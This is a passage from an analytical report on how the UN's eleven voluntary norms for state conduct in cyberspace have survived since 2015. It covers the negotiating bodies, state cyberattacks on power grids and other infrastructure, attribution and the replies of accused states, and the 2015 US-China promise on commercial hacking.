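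Speakers also had different infrastructure in mind. Ghana said it had designated thirteen critical sectors. Vanuatu asked other states to affirm that the norms protect its disaster-warning network, on which 83 islands depend. China wanted a norm against both damaging infrastructure and stealing important data from it, so it presumably does not think the current norm covers theft.

### The group that failed in 2017

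The 2015 experts chose their words carefully when describing how a victim state may respond. They noted states' "inherent right" to take measures recognised in the UN Charter, but did not write "self-defence". They also listed the main principles of the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law), which limits whom and what armies may attack, but did not name that law. The next group, with twenty-five members, tried to be more explicit and broke up in June 2017 without a report.

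Several members then explained their positions publicly. Michele Markoff, the American expert, said the report had to state how international law applies in cyberspace, including the law on self-defence, countermeasures and armed conflict. She concluded that governments unwilling to confirm these rules believed they could do as they liked there. Cuba's expert, Miguel Rodríguez, objected that the draft would turn cyberspace into a "theater of military operations". The UN Charter allows a state to defend itself by force against an armed attack, and he refused to treat a malicious use of computers as equivalent to one. He feared that powerful states would use the comparison to justify sanctions and even military action. China published no explanation, but Russia's envoy, Andrey Krutskikh, accused some countries of trying to impose rules that suited only themselves.

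Markoff's argument was stronger on the law of armed conflict. That law applies to a war whether or not anyone approves of it, so confirming that it covers computers does not authorise an attack. Switzerland was still making this argument for a group of 33 states in July 2026, according to the United Nations transcript. Cuba's objection is stronger against self-defence and countermeasures, because these permit a state to do things it otherwise may not. Such rights are most useful to governments that can identify their attackers and hit back. The experts had agreed in 2015 on what states should not do, but in 2017 they could not agree on how a victim may punish a breach.

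The 2015 text survived this failure partly because the group produced no report that could change it. The General Assembly's earlier resolution endorsing the norms still stood. The governments had also been arguing about the law, and none had asked the others to give up the eleven norms.

Some observers still thought the process was finished. In *The End of Cyber Norms* (2017), Alex Grigsby, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the major powers' differences ran too deep for the UN to bridge. Anders Henriksen, a Danish law professor, reached a similar conclusion in *The end of the road for the UN GGE process* (2019). He expected states to turn from global projects to agreements among like-minded governments.

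### Two bodies, and then one

In late 2018 the rivals set up competing bodies. Russia proposed an Open-ended Working Group (OEWG), a negotiating group open to every member state, and won the General Assembly vote 119 to 46. The United States proposed another GGE and won 138 to 12. Many states voted for both. Russia's resolution also contained its own version of the norms, with additions such as a demand that states substantiate their accusations.

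Both bodies reached consensus in 2021. The OEWG's March report was the first in which negotiators from the whole membership reaffirmed the norms line by line rather than endorsing the work of a small group. Iran dissociated itself from parts of the text but did not block it. In May the GGE issued guidance on how to carry out each of the eleven norms, based on the 2015 wording. All twenty-five of its members also agreed to note that the law of armed conflict applies only in situations of armed conflict, and that recalling its principles does not encourage conflict.

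These reports are the best evidence that Grigsby and Henriksen underestimated how much the rivals still wanted a common text. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said in July 2026 that in her nine years in office, cyber security had stood out as a subject on which states regularly reached consensus, even when relations between them were bad (United Nations transcript of her opening statement). Her office supports the talks, so she could hardly have said otherwise, but the record backs up her claim. *Five Things the UN Permanent Mechanism on Cybersecurity Must Actually Deliver*, an opinion piece on CircleID, raises a criticism that this record does not answer. It describes three decades in which consensus documents piled up while states' behaviour did not meaningfully change.

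A second OEWG worked from 2021 to July 2025 and spent much of that time debating what should replace it. France led a campaign for a "programme of action", Russia wanted a permanent OEWG, and China proposed something in between, as Christina Rupp recounts in RUSI's *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later*. On 11 July 2025 the group adopted by consensus a final report that confirmed the eleven norms and set up the Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on state conduct in cyberspace. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, notes that great-power rivalry was outpacing the work on norms during those four years.

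The negotiators reached agreement by promising less. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, they revised the report three times, and recommendations or decisions in the first draft became topics for the Global Mechanism to keep debating. They also removed explicit references to international humanitarian law but kept proposals for new binding conventions, which only a minority supported. Digital Watch, a Geneva-based service, reported that many delegations complained about this during the final talks. Grigsby and Henriksen were wrong about the process, but the legal dispute that broke up the 2017 group remained unresolved eight years later.

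### What a single objection can do

The Global Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus, a rule that states affirmed in March 2026 (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). Consensus here requires only that nobody objects, so a government that dislikes a text can keep quiet and let it pass, as Iran did in 2021.

The rule protects whatever states have already agreed. If China proposes a norm on artificial intelligence, the United States can block it. If the United States then proposes to delete the sentence that allows states to add norms over time, Iran can block that. Iran relied on that sentence in July 2026, when it asked the chair to compile a draft of additional norms. The other side can respond that states should first carry out the eleven existing norms, which Iran cannot delete on its own.

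*The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* (2026), from the EU-funded research project EU Cyber Direct, describes the rule as a de facto veto for every state. It also notes that the OEWGs had expiry dates, which pushed negotiators to settle as the last day approached. The Global Mechanism has a review conference every five years, which can change how it works but does not decide whether it continues. Governments that expect to meet indefinitely can wait for better terms, much as Fearon argued about long-lasting agreements in general.

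But the consensus rule doesn't guarantee that new reports will repeat an old text. Governments draft each report afresh, and any one of them can block a sentence. This is how the 2025 report could omit humanitarian law even though the GGE's 2021 sentence on it still stands. The eleven norms could have been left out in the same way if one government had refused to restate them, but none did. The consensus rule therefore explains why nobody could repeal the norms, but not why every government kept reaffirming them.

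The consensus rule also doesn't bind the General Assembly, which can vote. Russia used a vote there to create the first OEWG, and a majority could adopt a competing list of norms the same way. China is wary of majorities inside the Global Mechanism too. When others suggested in July that the chair should pick discussion topics with broad support, the Chinese delegate objected that this would turn consensus into a kind of voting, according to the United Nations transcript.

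### The first session of the Global Mechanism

At the first substantive plenary session, on 20–24 July 2026, states adopted an agenda for 2026 and 2027. They had failed to agree even on an agenda in March, when Iran and Russia complained that one item did not match the wording of the mandate, as Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* describes. In July they neither added nor dropped any norms.

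The chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also co-chairs the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, confirmed the leaders of two informal thematic groups. Australia and Egypt will lead the group on threats to critical infrastructure, and Malaysia and the Netherlands the group on helping states build up their defences, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Russia, China and Iran had wanted these appointments to require consensus too. López sent out guiding questions for the groups in mid-November, and they are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

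States at the session were again divided mainly over whether new rules should be legally binding. Russia and several other states want binding rules, while most Western states, led by the United States, insist on voluntary ones, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Всемирный механизм в действии* (2026). NAIIS (2026), a Russian association for information security, also records that the Russian delegation particularly emphasised binding agreements. Cuba called voluntary norms an intermediate step towards a treaty with permanent monitoring, and said the expert groups' norms are not universally accepted because not every state helped write them. But Cuba has let several reports endorsing those norms go through, and Vanuatu told the same meeting that every state in the room had agreed to them.

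China asked for new norms on artificial intelligence, data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. Its statement on norms did not call for a treaty, although the Stimson Center counts it among the states that want one. Most other speakers wanted to carry out the existing norms before writing more. Tonga, which had recently lost the use of its national health information system to ransomware, said that drafting new language took time away from carrying out the existing norms. Brazil thought states could do both, as long as there was consensus.

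Ukraine questioned whether a treaty would help. Its delegate said that the UN Charter is legally binding and Russia has breached it anyway. A binding treaty might still make a difference, and Cuba could answer that its proposed treaty would include monitoring. Neither side explained how anyone would monitor a government's hackers.

*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that the session also opened without 50 of the 92 organisations that had sought accreditation. At least one state had objected to each of the 50, and Russia alone had objected to 43. One objection is enough, and the objecting state need not give a reason. An objection therefore keeps out an organisation that would otherwise have been admitted, whereas an objection to a norm preserves the existing position. According to Kommersant, Russia complained that some of the applicants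 had made politicised assessments in the past. European states had also turned down some Russian organisations. López consulted the eight objecting states, and none changed its mind.

Hakmeh and Kaspar warn that the talks will lose touch with the people who run and defend networks. The loss could be larger than they suggest, because many of the excluded organisations respond to attacks or track the groups behind them. The process has no inspectors, so these organisations are among the most likely to notice that a state has broken a norm.

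### Why a treaty on crime was easier

The same governments negotiated a binding convention on cybercrime while they were failing to agree on binding rules for their own conduct. Russia proposed it in 2019 and won the vote to start talks by 79 to 60, with most Western states against. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted the text without a vote. More than sixty states, including Russia and China, signed it in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States had allowed the text to be adopted but did not sign it there.

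The convention is mostly about private criminals. States that join must make certain acts crimes, such as breaking into computer systems, and help each other collect evidence. They do not promise to stop spying on each other or to keep their military hackers out of other countries' power grids. The negotiators could also borrow from the Budapest Convention, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty that already set out most of the offences and procedures.

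It also helped that states keep much of their freedom when they join. A state may refuse a request that it considers a threat to its sovereignty or security, so Russia does not have to hand over evidence against hackers whom its intelligence services find useful. The CircleID piece likewise notes that the convention relies on cooperation, which limits what it can do when a government protects criminals on its territory. This is close to what Downs and colleagues would predict, since states accepted binding duties that they could mostly control.

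The voting rule differed too. The negotiating committee had to seek consensus, but if that failed, two-thirds of the states voting could settle a point. In August 2024 Iran forced votes on deleting several human rights safeguards and lost. It could delay the text but could not veto it, and the committee then approved the whole draft without a vote. The threat of being outvoted gives a government a reason to settle for what it can get, but no government faces that threat in the Global Mechanism.

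### Did vagueness keep the text alive?

A cynical explanation is that the norms survive because they are too vague to break and nobody checks. There is some evidence that vagueness helped. In 2015 the experts reached agreement by leaving out the word "self-defence", and the 2017 attempt to be more explicit failed.

Vague language did not always survive. Negotiators cut the references to humanitarian law in 2025, even though these had been hedged from the beginning. Meanwhile, some precise language lasted. Norm (k) is fairly exact, since a government can easily tell whether it has hacked another state's emergency response team, and it has lasted as long as norm (a), which is little more than an encouragement. However, states reaffirm the eleven norms as a package, so the survival of the list cannot show which wording helped. The rivals also let the cybercrime convention through, although it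 is much longer and more detailed than the norms. The passages that failed in 2017 and 2025 all dealt with war or with what a state may do to another that has wronged it.

The lack of checking is a better explanation. A government risks little by reaffirming a norm if nobody will compare its conduct with the text. States have been slow to accept even mild scrutiny. In 2024 the OEWG drew up a voluntary checklist of practical steps for carrying out the norms, but it is still a draft. The Netherlands would like to base self-reporting on it, while Iran will discuss it only alongside new norms. The EU and Canada have published accounts of how they carry out the norms, but these describe laws, agencies and emergency plans, which a government can report without revealing what its own hackers do abroad. Still, nobody has tried the norms with real inspection, so we can't know whether they would have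 collapsed under it.

Governments do not bother to leave because the norms burden them little, and they keep coming back partly because they can use the norms in arguments. Ukraine used them in July to accuse Russia. Iran accused the United States and Israel of cyber operations against its critical infrastructure, and presented these as evidence that the existing norms had gaps. Tonga, which could not retaliate against anybody, told the meeting that "the norms are our protection". A government that disowned the list would gain almost nothing, since nobody makes it comply, and it would find it harder to complain when it was the victim.

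## What states did in cyberspace after agreeing

The UN General Assembly endorsed the eleven norms on 23 December 2015. The same afternoon, hackers opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies in Ukraine, and about 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours. Many attacks since then have also tested norm (f), under which states should not damage critical infrastructure or impair its services. Outsiders can check compliance with this norm more easily than with most of the others, because blackouts are harder to hide than data theft.

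### Operations blamed on Russia

The hackers had entered the Ukrainian companies' office networks months earlier through infected email attachments. They stole passwords, reached the control systems and opened the breakers remotely while staff watched the cursors move on their screens. Crews had to drive to the substations and close the breakers by hand. On 17 December 2016, a second attack cut off power to part of Kyiv for about an hour. This time the malware, which researchers call Industroyer, sent the commands automatically.

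Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the first blackout, but Western governments took years. Britain publicly blamed the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, in February 2020. That October, US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over both blackouts and several other operations. Unlike most accusations, the indictment names the men and describes their methods, but no court has tested it because the officers are in Russia.

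The same indictment covers NotPetya. On 27 June 2017 this malware spread through an update to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies use to file their taxes. It displayed a ransom demand but could not restore the files even if victims paid. It hit Ukrainian banks, ministries and power companies, then spread abroad and severely disrupted firms such as the Danish shipping line Maersk. A White House official later put the total damage at about $10 billion. Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military in February 2018. Norm (f) covers only intentional damage, so it applies more clearly to the damage in Ukraine than to the damage at Maersk, which the attackers may not have intended.

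On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Ukraine's army used the network, as did about 5,800 German wind turbines, which kept turning but lost their remote monitoring. The EU, Britain and the United States blamed Russia that May, and the EU added that such conduct contradicted what all UN members, including Russia, had said they expected of each other. Norm (f) covers only operations that break international law, and an army's communications are normally a lawful target in war, so disrupting the Ukrainian army's network may not have violated the norm, but that argument is harder to make for the German turbines.

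Hackers attacked Poland's energy system on 29 and 30 December 2025, when the country was not at war. The attack was the gravest operation that governments formally attributed to another state in 2026. The security company Dragos found that it disrupted about 30 wind, solar and other small generating sites and damaged some equipment beyond repair (The Hacker News, *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid*, 2026). The attackers also targeted a plant that heats the homes of nearly 500,000 people. Defences stopped the worst of the attack, and nobody lost power.

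SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia's FSB* (2026) reports that Britain and the EU blamed Centre 16 of the FSB, Russia's security service. Experts disagree about the culprit. The Ukrainian trade site Oil Review (2026) notes that Polish authorities also pointed to groups linked to the FSB, while researchers at the security company ESET found technical traces typical of Sandworm, the GRU unit behind the Ukrainian blackouts. Dragos named a group that overlaps with Sandworm, with medium confidence. The FSB and the GRU are both Russian agencies and may have worked together, but the disagreement shows that investigators can be wrong about who ordered even a well-studied attack.

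### Access to American infrastructure

In May 2023 Microsoft and several Western governments reported that Chinese state hackers, whom Microsoft calls Volt Typhoon, had entered infrastructure networks in the United States, including on Guam. In February 2024 US agencies said the group had compromised communications, energy, transport and water organisations and kept access to some of them for at least five years, though nobody has shown that it damaged anything. The group relied on stolen passwords and on tools already on the machines, which left little malware for defenders to find.

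US agencies concluded that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, perhaps over Taiwan. They based this largely on the choice of victims, since a local water company has little information that would justify five years of spying. Dragos, which sells protection for industrial systems, reached a similar view about a group that broke into US electric, oil and gas companies in 2025 and that it considers closely linked to Volt Typhoon. "Nothing that they were taking was useful for intellectual property," its chief executive, Robert M. Lee, told reporters, in an article reposted on SoylentNews. His company benefits when customers worry about sabotage, but his inference is still reasonable, though it concerns what the hackers intended rather than what they had done.

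The intrusions have continued. *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (Jones, 2026) describes court records of a campaign that ran for years through hijacked internet-connected devices. Its targets included the Department of Energy and power companies.

### Accusations against the United States and its allies

In June 2019 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning. Its sources were current and former officials, most of them unnamed, and neither government published technical evidence. If the report was right, the Americans had done in Russia much the same thing they later accused China of doing in the United States.

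China made a more detailed charge in October 2025. Its Ministry of State Security said that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had spied on staff at the National Time Service Center in Xi'an from March 2022, through a flaw in a foreign brand of phone. The centre keeps the official time on which China's banks, power grids and telephone networks depend. According to the ministry, the NSA used stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers, deployed 42 hacking tools in 2023 and 2024, and tried to reach the high-precision timing system. China did not claim that any clock had gone wrong. Chinese investigators published technical details, but outside researchers cannot examine the computers to check them.

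Iran reports that cyberattacks have disrupted its services. In December 2023 a hacking group calling itself Predatory Sparrow, which Iran links to Israel, put about 70% of the country's petrol stations out of service. Iran's delegate told the UN in July 2026 that during American and Israeli military attacks that February, more than 100 cyberattacks a day had struck targets including banks, telephone networks and fuel distribution (United Nations transcript). He gave no technical evidence for the total, which could include many trivial attacks.

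The United States came closest to admitting an operation after its raid on Caracas in January 2026, in which it captured Nicolás Maduro. Donald Trump said that the city's lights had largely gone out "due to a certain expertise that we have". Unnamed officials then told the *New York Times* that a cyber operation had cut the power. American aircraft were also bombing targets around the city that night, so outsiders can't easily tell what caused each outage. If the officials were right, the operation disrupted the public's electricity more than the attack on Poland did.

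### Spying, preparing and attacking

All these operations began in roughly the same way. Hackers got into a network, stole passwords, mapped the systems and tried to keep a way back in. At this stage a spy and a saboteur may do the same things. In Ukraine, the intrusion of spring 2015 could have been mistaken for espionage until someone opened the circuit breakers in December.

Dragos describes two Russian-linked groups that divide the work. The first gains access to industrial systems and studies them, sometimes for long periods, and the second uses that access when it chooses. The first group scanned industrial devices in the United States as recently as July 2025, with no reported disruption afterwards. Defenders who find only the first group cannot know whether the second will follow.

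Norm (f) clearly covers the final attack. It does not clearly cover spying, which international law does not ban in general and which most governments practise. Gaining access for later use falls between the two. The norm's wording concerns damage and impaired use, and a power grid with an idle intruder still delivers electricity, though one can argue that the hidden foothold already impairs the grid because the operator can no longer rely on it and has to spend heavily to remove the intruder.

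Governments interpret the norm on critical infrastructure broadly when they are the victims. The US delegate told the July meeting that some members were "planning and conducting" malicious operations against others' infrastructure, treating preparation as part of the offence. Portugal went further, according to the United Nations transcript, saying that large-scale, state-linked theft of personal and commercial data raised concerns under the same norm, though it did not name a country. Meyer cites the widespread placing of malware in rivals' power grids and water systems as evidence that states often ignore the norms.

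Read broadly, the norm would prohibit both Volt Typhoon's intrusions and what the United States reportedly did in Russia. The major powers therefore have a reason to leave the norm's scope unsettled, so that each can complain about the other's footholds without promising to give up its own.

### Naming the state responsible

With no court or inspectors to turn to, states most often respond to a breach by publicly naming the state they hold responsible. Investigators compare code, servers and working habits with those from earlier operations, and intelligence agencies may add evidence from intercepted messages or human sources that they will not reveal. Hackers can plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics contained traces pointing to North Korea, but US prosecutors later charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

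A government then has to decide whether to say what it knows. Speaking out may reveal a source or oblige it to act. In July 2026 an attack kept a small British power plant offline for four days, and newspaper sources blamed Iran. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the energy minister, Michael Shanks, confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator" but did not name the plant. Sweden, however, announced this year that a pro-Russian group with links to Russian intelligence was behind a largely unsuccessful attack on a heating plant in 2025. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatches from the front lines of Russia-linked cyberattacks on Europe* says this was the first time Swedish authorities had openly made such a link.

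Joint attributions have become faster. Britain and the United States took more than four years to blame the GRU for the first Ukrainian blackout, under eight months for NotPetya and under three for Viasat. The Polish case took six and a half months. In the model of repeated promises, faster attribution helps only if a penalty follows. After the Polish attack, the EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations and Britain added 24 names, according to Oil Review. The sanctions freeze assets and ban travel, which probably matters little to intelligence officers who keep their savings in Moscow. They may matter more to the private companies that the EU accuses of working for Russian intelligence.

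Sanctions also serve other ends, so it is hard to interpret them as punishment for breaking a norm. In August 2026 the United States sanctioned several Iranians for extensive intrusions into American infrastructure. The Treasury announced this as part of a larger package meant to put pressure on Iran while Washington tried to reopen the Strait of Hormuz (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*). A hacker's government might reasonably conclude that the sanctions would have come even without the intrusions.

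### What the accused said

A state can answer an accusation by denying the facts, admitting them with an excuse, claiming a right to act, or keeping quiet. The table sorts the main replies.

| Operation | Accused | Public reply | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian blackouts, 2015 and 2016 | Russia | Its services have never carried out hacking attacks | Denial |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russia | The charge is groundless and Russophobic | Denial |
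| Viasat, 2022 | Russia | It does not conduct such operations | Denial |
| Poland, 2025 | Russia | Western accusations are false, and the accusers have shown no evidence | Denial and countercharge |
| Volt Typhoon | China | The United States invented the story | Denial |
| Russian grid, reported in 2019 | United States | Trump called the report untrue, and officials declined to discuss it | Denial and silence |
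| Chinese time service | United States | The NSA neither confirms nor denies such claims | Silence |
| Iran, February 2026 | Israel | The claims are "ridiculous and exaggerated" | Denial |
| Iran, February 2026 | United States | The delegate was "glad" Iran had noticed that cyberspace was changing | Near a claim of right |
| Caracas, 2026 | United States | Trump credited American expertise | Near a claim of right |

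Denial is the most common response in the table, and no state offers an excuse. Russia could have argued that Viasat was a military target, or that NotPetya spread further than anyone intended. Either argument would have accepted the norm and disputed only whether Russia had broken it, but would also have admitted that Russia carried out the operation.

China may have answered differently in private. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that at a meeting in Geneva the previous December, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the infrastructure intrusions to American support for Taiwan. The Americans present took this as an admission and a warning. The account comes from the American side, and even the American officials found the remarks ambiguous. But if they understood correctly, China was publicly denying the operation while privately using it as a threat, which required the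 Americans to know that China was responsible.

### Disputes that damage a norm

In *Things We Lost in the Fire* (2020), the political scientists Nicole Deitelhoff and Lisbeth Zimmermann distinguish two kinds of dispute over norms. In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. In a dispute over validity, one side rejects the norm itself. They argue that disputes over application can leave a norm intact or even strengthen it, because the parties have to spell out what it means, but that widespread disputes over validity are likely to weaken it.

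Arguments about whether a foothold in a power grid breaches norm (f) are disputes over application. A government that claimed a general right to black out its rivals' cities in peacetime would be disputing the norm's validity, and none has done so at the UN. Most of the replies in the table dispute the facts, because the state denies that it was responsible. Such a denial doesn't challenge the norm, but states also have other reasons to deny an operation, such as avoiding retaliation and protecting their methods. The distinction between application and validity is also less useful when a dispute over application is never resolved. If rivals permanently disagree about whether preparing an attack breaches the norm, it gives no protection against preparation, even if they all sincerely support it.

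Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argue in *Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (2012) that a norm starts to decay when some states break it and others fail to punish them. More states then break it, and the expectation of compliance collapses. A competing norm may replace the old one, or the old one may just disappear. They expect a precise norm to collapse faster in unstable conditions, while a vague one tends to erode gradually because states can reinterpret it.

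Norm (f) fits the early part of this account. States have broken it repeatedly, the punishments have been mild, and several governments now appear to keep access to each other's infrastructure. It does not yet fit the last part, because victims still complain and most of the accused still deny responsibility. Caracas is a single episode so far, but it is the most worrying one because a president boasted about the result without arguing that the norm allowed it. None of the 35 opening statements in the UN's July session on norms mentioned Venezuela.

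### How states used the norms in July 2026

Only three of those 35 statements accused a named state of breaching the norms, even in general terms, according to the United Nations transcript. Ukraine accused Russia, Iran accused the United States and Israel, and Israel accused Iran. Most of the others discussed laws, training and checklists. Speakers had been blunter under the previous agenda item, on threats, when Romania and others condemned Russia.

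Ukraine accused Russia of violating two norms, one by attacking Ukrainian infrastructure and the other, norm (c), by letting ransomware gangs work from Russian territory. Russia called the accusations groundless. It said that Ukraine sheltered thousands of fraudulent call centres, that Ukrainian officials had openly boasted of cyberattacks on Russia, and that there was "no more brazen violator" of the framework than Ukraine. The next morning Ukraine accused Russia of disinformation and cited Russia's occupation of Ukrainian land, but did not address the alleged cyberattacks (United Nations transcript). It could have claimed a right of self-defence, since it was fighting an invasion.

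During the discussion of threats, Russia had also said that accusers had neither published proof nor used the UN directory of contacts, through which states can ask each other about incidents. It cited the demand in its own 2018 resolution that accusations be substantiated. The demand is fair in principle, and the experts' 2015 report contains almost the same sentence. But states have not agreed how much proof is enough or who would judge it, so an accused state can always say there is too little.

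Software produced the transcripts, so these quotations may contain errors. Israel appears to complain that certain states have "floated" the norms, when the delegate almost certainly said "flouted". In another passage, Ukraine lists International Criminal Court warrants against Vladimir Putin and others for the "crime of aggression". The warrant for Putin concerns the deportation of children, so either the speaker or the software made a mistake. Russia's remarks also went through an interpreter, so their general meaning is more reliable than their exact wording.

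The *EU Statement* (2026), which the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) published from the UN talks' discussion of threats, confirms that the EU was still using the norms as grounds for complaint. It calls the use of proxy hackers contrary to the norms on territory and critical infrastructure, and names Russia as a state that uses such hackers. It also gives Russia's use of them as a reason why Estonia, with the EU's support, had objected to the Russian company Positive Technologies taking part in the talks. The alleged breach therefore had a small practical consequence.

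### What incident counts can show

A list of famous breaches like these can't show how often states hold back. Two datasets also include lesser-known cases. The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), run by several European research institutes, collects publicly reported operations with a political dimension and records the target, the effects and who blamed whom. The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data cover only pairs of rival states, and their second version lists 429 incidents between 2000 and 2020.

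Both datasets can show which rivals are caught most often, what they target and how severe the known effects are. They are most reliable on destructive attacks, which tend to have visible effects. It is therefore fairly safe to say that hackers rarely cause blackouts, even though many states seem able to get into power companies' networks. The datasets are much less reliable on espionage and footholds, which depend on staying hidden. Volt Typhoon, for example, would have been missing from any count made during its first years.

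Trends in recorded incidents are especially easy to misread because detection rates can change. Suppose states carry out 100 operations in one year and outsiders discover 30% of them. A few years later, states carry out only 70, but outsiders discover 60%. Recorded incidents would rise from 30 to 42 even though operations had fallen by 30%. Coverage is also uneven, because many of the companies that publish detailed reports are Western and have more reason to expose Russian or Chinese hackers than American ones.

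Researchers also have to decide what to count. Albania told the July meeting that it had recorded more than 17 million attempted attacks in 2026, only nine of which became confirmed incidents. Both figures are correct, but counting attempts would make states' behavior look much worse than counting confirmed incidents.

Even with a perfect count, researchers could not tell what the norms had changed, because every UN member has endorsed them and no states are left to serve as a control group. Comparing the years before and after 2015 doesn't solve this, because rivals were already showing restraint before then. Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, who helped build the dyadic dataset, found in a 2014 article that only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals had engaged in known cyber conflict between 2001 and 2011, mostly at a low level.

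The rarity of blackouts has other good explanations. Attacks on power grids are difficult, may provoke retaliation, and usually end access that the attacker spent years gaining. A state already at war may also find missiles more dependable. A group that keeps its access to a grid for five years without disrupting power may be respecting the norm or waiting for a war, and the datasets would record no damage in either case.

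## Two bilateral cyber bargains: trade secrets in 2015 and ransomware in 2021

Two bargains between individual governments are easier to test than the UN norms, because each covered one kind of hacking, began on a known date and followed public pressure from Washington. In September 2015 China promised not to steal trade secrets for the benefit of its companies. In June 2021 Russia agreed to talks about ransomware gangs on its territory, which scramble victims' files and demand money to restore them. Seven months later it arrested some gang members.

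Both bargains relied on leverage, the power to make another government worse off if it refuses or better off if it agrees. They also involved issue linkage, which ties a promise on one subject to rewards or penalties on another. For example, a threat to freeze a Chinese company's assets may change what Chinese hackers do, even if the company has never employed a hacker.

### What Obama and Xi agreed

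During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The White House's *FACT SHEET* (2015) counts trade secrets and other confidential business information as intellectual property, and limits the promise to theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

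Under that limit, China could still spy on the US government and armed forces. It could also break into an aircraft maker to learn a fighter's weaknesses, as long as it was not trying to help a Chinese competitor. The promise did not cover sabotage or preparation for it, so it did not prohibit Volt Typhoon's footholds in American infrastructure.

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help in dealing with malicious cyber activity, to set up a hotline, and to hold high-level talks twice a year to review how well they were handling those requests.

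Most of the burden fell on China. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), Obama said that the United States did not spy for commercial gain. If that was true, the promise did not require the United States to change its behavior. But it also meant that the United States could not answer a breach in kind unless it began stealing designs for American firms and decided which firms should get them. The promise therefore had to rest on what Guzman and Meyer call retaliation, in this case sanctions, rather than on reciprocity.

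Xi admitted nothing. He said that China opposed and fought the theft of commercial secrets, and that the Americans should raise any concerns through existing channels.

### The pressure before the promise

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant published evidence that a Chinese military unit had spent years stealing from companies. The Chinese government called such accusations unfounded. Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying soon drew attention away from the thefts and gave China an easy reply.

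The United States went further in May 2014, when prosecutors charged five officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) with hacking firms including U.S. Steel, Alcoa and Westinghouse. According to FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), this was the first time the United States had charged foreign officials with commercial cyber espionage. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on people and companies behind serious cyberattacks or the theft of trade secrets. By September newspapers were reporting that his administration was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* records that Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop" days before the visit.

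Obama kept the threat of sanctions in place after the promise. Standing next to Xi, he said he would use sanctions against cyber criminals for past or future acts, and that the question now was whether actions would follow words.

### When the hacking fell

FireEye published the first detailed study of the results in June 2016. It examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or otherwise supporting Chinese state interests, and counted how often they had broken into a victim's network remotely. Between early 2013 and mid-2016 it found 262 such intrusions, 182 of them in the United States and 80 in 25 other countries.

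More than 70 intrusions were active in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). These figures seem to count an intrusion in every month that the hackers remained inside, since 262 new intrusions over 40 months would average fewer than seven a month. FireEye dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot be its whole cause. American intelligence officials largely agreed, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

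The hacking dropped further in the summer of 2015, as the two governments prepared for Xi's visit. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) describes this drop as the steepest. FireEye suggests that China may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during the visit. But if that were the only reason, the hacking should have picked up after Xi went home, and by the following spring it apparently had not.

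FireEye's study drew on its own investigations and on systems it monitored for customers, so it would have missed hackers who moved on to companies that did not use FireEye. Its counts for the last few months are also probably too low, because intrusions can stay hidden for a long time and FireEye had only weeks to discover any that began in May 2016. This lag cannot explain a decline that started two years earlier.

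Thirteen of the groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe or Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. A FireEye analyst told FCW that the company had tracked 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, though that figure may include groups with other kinds of targets.

### Why it fell

Publicity alone does not seem to have been enough. Fourteen months after Mandiant exposed the PLA unit, the count peaked at more than 70. The indictments came a month after that peak, so they fit the start of the decline much better than the exposure does. US officials later said that the Chinese military had scaled back its economic spying after the charges, according to CyberCureME's *Chinese hacking activity down sharply since mid-2014, researchers say*. Those officials had an interest in crediting their own policy, and the timing could still be a coincidence.

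Xi was also reorganising the armed forces. He wanted fewer separate military and civilian bodies running their own operations, and a FireEye manager told FCW that merging the PLA's cyber units may have caused an "administrative lull". But the largest changes came late, when China created a new branch of the military for cyber and related operations on 31 December 2015 and a joint command the following April. The reorganisation may help explain why the count stayed low in 2016, but it explains less well why the count began to fall in 2014, when Xi had taken only the first steps.

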